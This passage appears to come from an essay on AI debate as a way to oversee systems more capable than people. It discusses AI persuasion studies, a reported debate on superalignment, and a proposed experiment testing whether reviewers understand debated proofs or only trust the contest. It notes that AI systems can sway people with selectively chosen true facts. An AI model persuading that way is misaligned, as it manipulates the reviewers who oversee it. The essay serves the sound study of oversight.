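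The psychologist Tom Stafford regards the result as good news about human reason. In a comment quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if AI systems have to produce facts to persuade people, then what they can reasonably claim about the world limits what they can persuade people of. He adds that the participants had agreed to conversations averaging 14 minutes, and that people outside the study can decline to listen.

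Stafford's point is encouraging if the facts are accurate and someone presents the ones on the other side, as an opponent in a debate is meant to do. But twenty true facts can sway a person who doesn't see how they fit together, and a study of persuasion would count this as a success. A reviewer also can't protect herself by refusing to listen, because her job is to follow the debate.

People disagree about whether human institutions can cope with such systems at all. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for many years. Early on, Yudkowsky said he expected current human institutions, or anything close to them, to be incapable of "superalignment", which means making AI systems much more capable than people act as people intend. Irving signalled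 strong disagreement, and they later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

Debate matters to this disagreement because it would let an institution supervise work that none of its staff fully understand, as long as they can reliably judge the small arguments put to them. The audience was like a reviewer judging a debate with no clear winner. The raised hands showed that two people who had thought about the problem for years disagreed strongly, but listeners had to assess the arguments themselves to decide who was right.

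### An experiment on understanding

Researchers could find out how much people understand after a debate by testing it separately from their verdicts. Theorems that Lean has certified but few people have studied would be good material, mixed with false statements that Lean has disproved. The participants could be mathematicians from other fields. They would all spend the same amount of time on each statement, in one of four groups:

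- One group reads only the outline of an argument for the statement.
- One group reads the outline and follows a debate about it.
- One group sees the same debate's final disputed step and the arguments about it, but no outline.
- One group reads an AI system's best explanation, with no opponent.

Each participant gives a verdict and rates their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers then reveal whether the statement is true, so that a wrong verdict alone doesn't make anyone do badly on the rest of the test. For the true statements, participants write an explanation without looking at the material, rate their understanding again, and answer questions. Experts who don't know which group wrote each explanation could mark the explanations by repeatedly choosing the better of two, as experts did with students' summaries for Davies, Alcock and Jones.

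The theorem about primes and 24 is too easy for mathematicians, but it shows what the questions would look like.

| What the researchers want to know | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does she understand the disputed part? | Why is n² − 1 a multiple of 3? | One of n − 1, n and n + 1 is, and n isn't. |
| Does she understand the rest? | Why is it a multiple of 8? | n − 1 and n + 1 are neighbouring even numbers, so one is a multiple of 4. |
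| Can she adapt the argument? | Without calculating, is 35² − 1 a multiple of 24? | Yes, because 35 isn't a multiple of 2 or 3. |
| Does she know where it breaks down? | What goes wrong for n = 9? | 9² − 1 is 80, a multiple of 8 but not of 3. |

If reviewers did much better on the disputed part than on the rest, that would suggest a debate teaches people mainly about the steps it examines. But challengers don't choose their targets at random, and they might prefer the hardest steps. The researchers should therefore pick the disputed subclaim at random in some of the debates.

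Researchers could also measure how much people trust the contest. In half the debates, the challenger would be a much weaker model. Participants would learn this only after giving their verdicts and rating their confidence, and would then rate their confidence again. Someone who had grasped the argument would have little reason to change her rating, while someone relying on the challenger should become much less sure. This design avoids lying to participants, who might see through a lie anyway.

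The experiment would have to be fairly large. If half the people who read only the outline can adapt the argument to a new case, and a debate raises this to 60%, the researchers need about 385 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person answers for four true statements, each group needs roughly 100 people, and somewhat more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Irving has said he hopes to see more debate experiments with human participants, and these questions would add little to the cost of one. The researchers should also publish their predictions and methods of analysis before they start. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends this kind of preregistration to help scientists discover that they understand less than they thought.

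The most worrying result would be that reviewers give accurate verdicts and rate their own understanding highly but can't answer the questions. Such a reviewer might correctly approve a train for a level, dry line, and then be asked about a line that falls by one metre in every hundred. On that slope gravity cancels about a tenth of the braking, so the train needs about 505 metres to stop. If she believes she understands why the train is safe, she may not think to ask for another debate.
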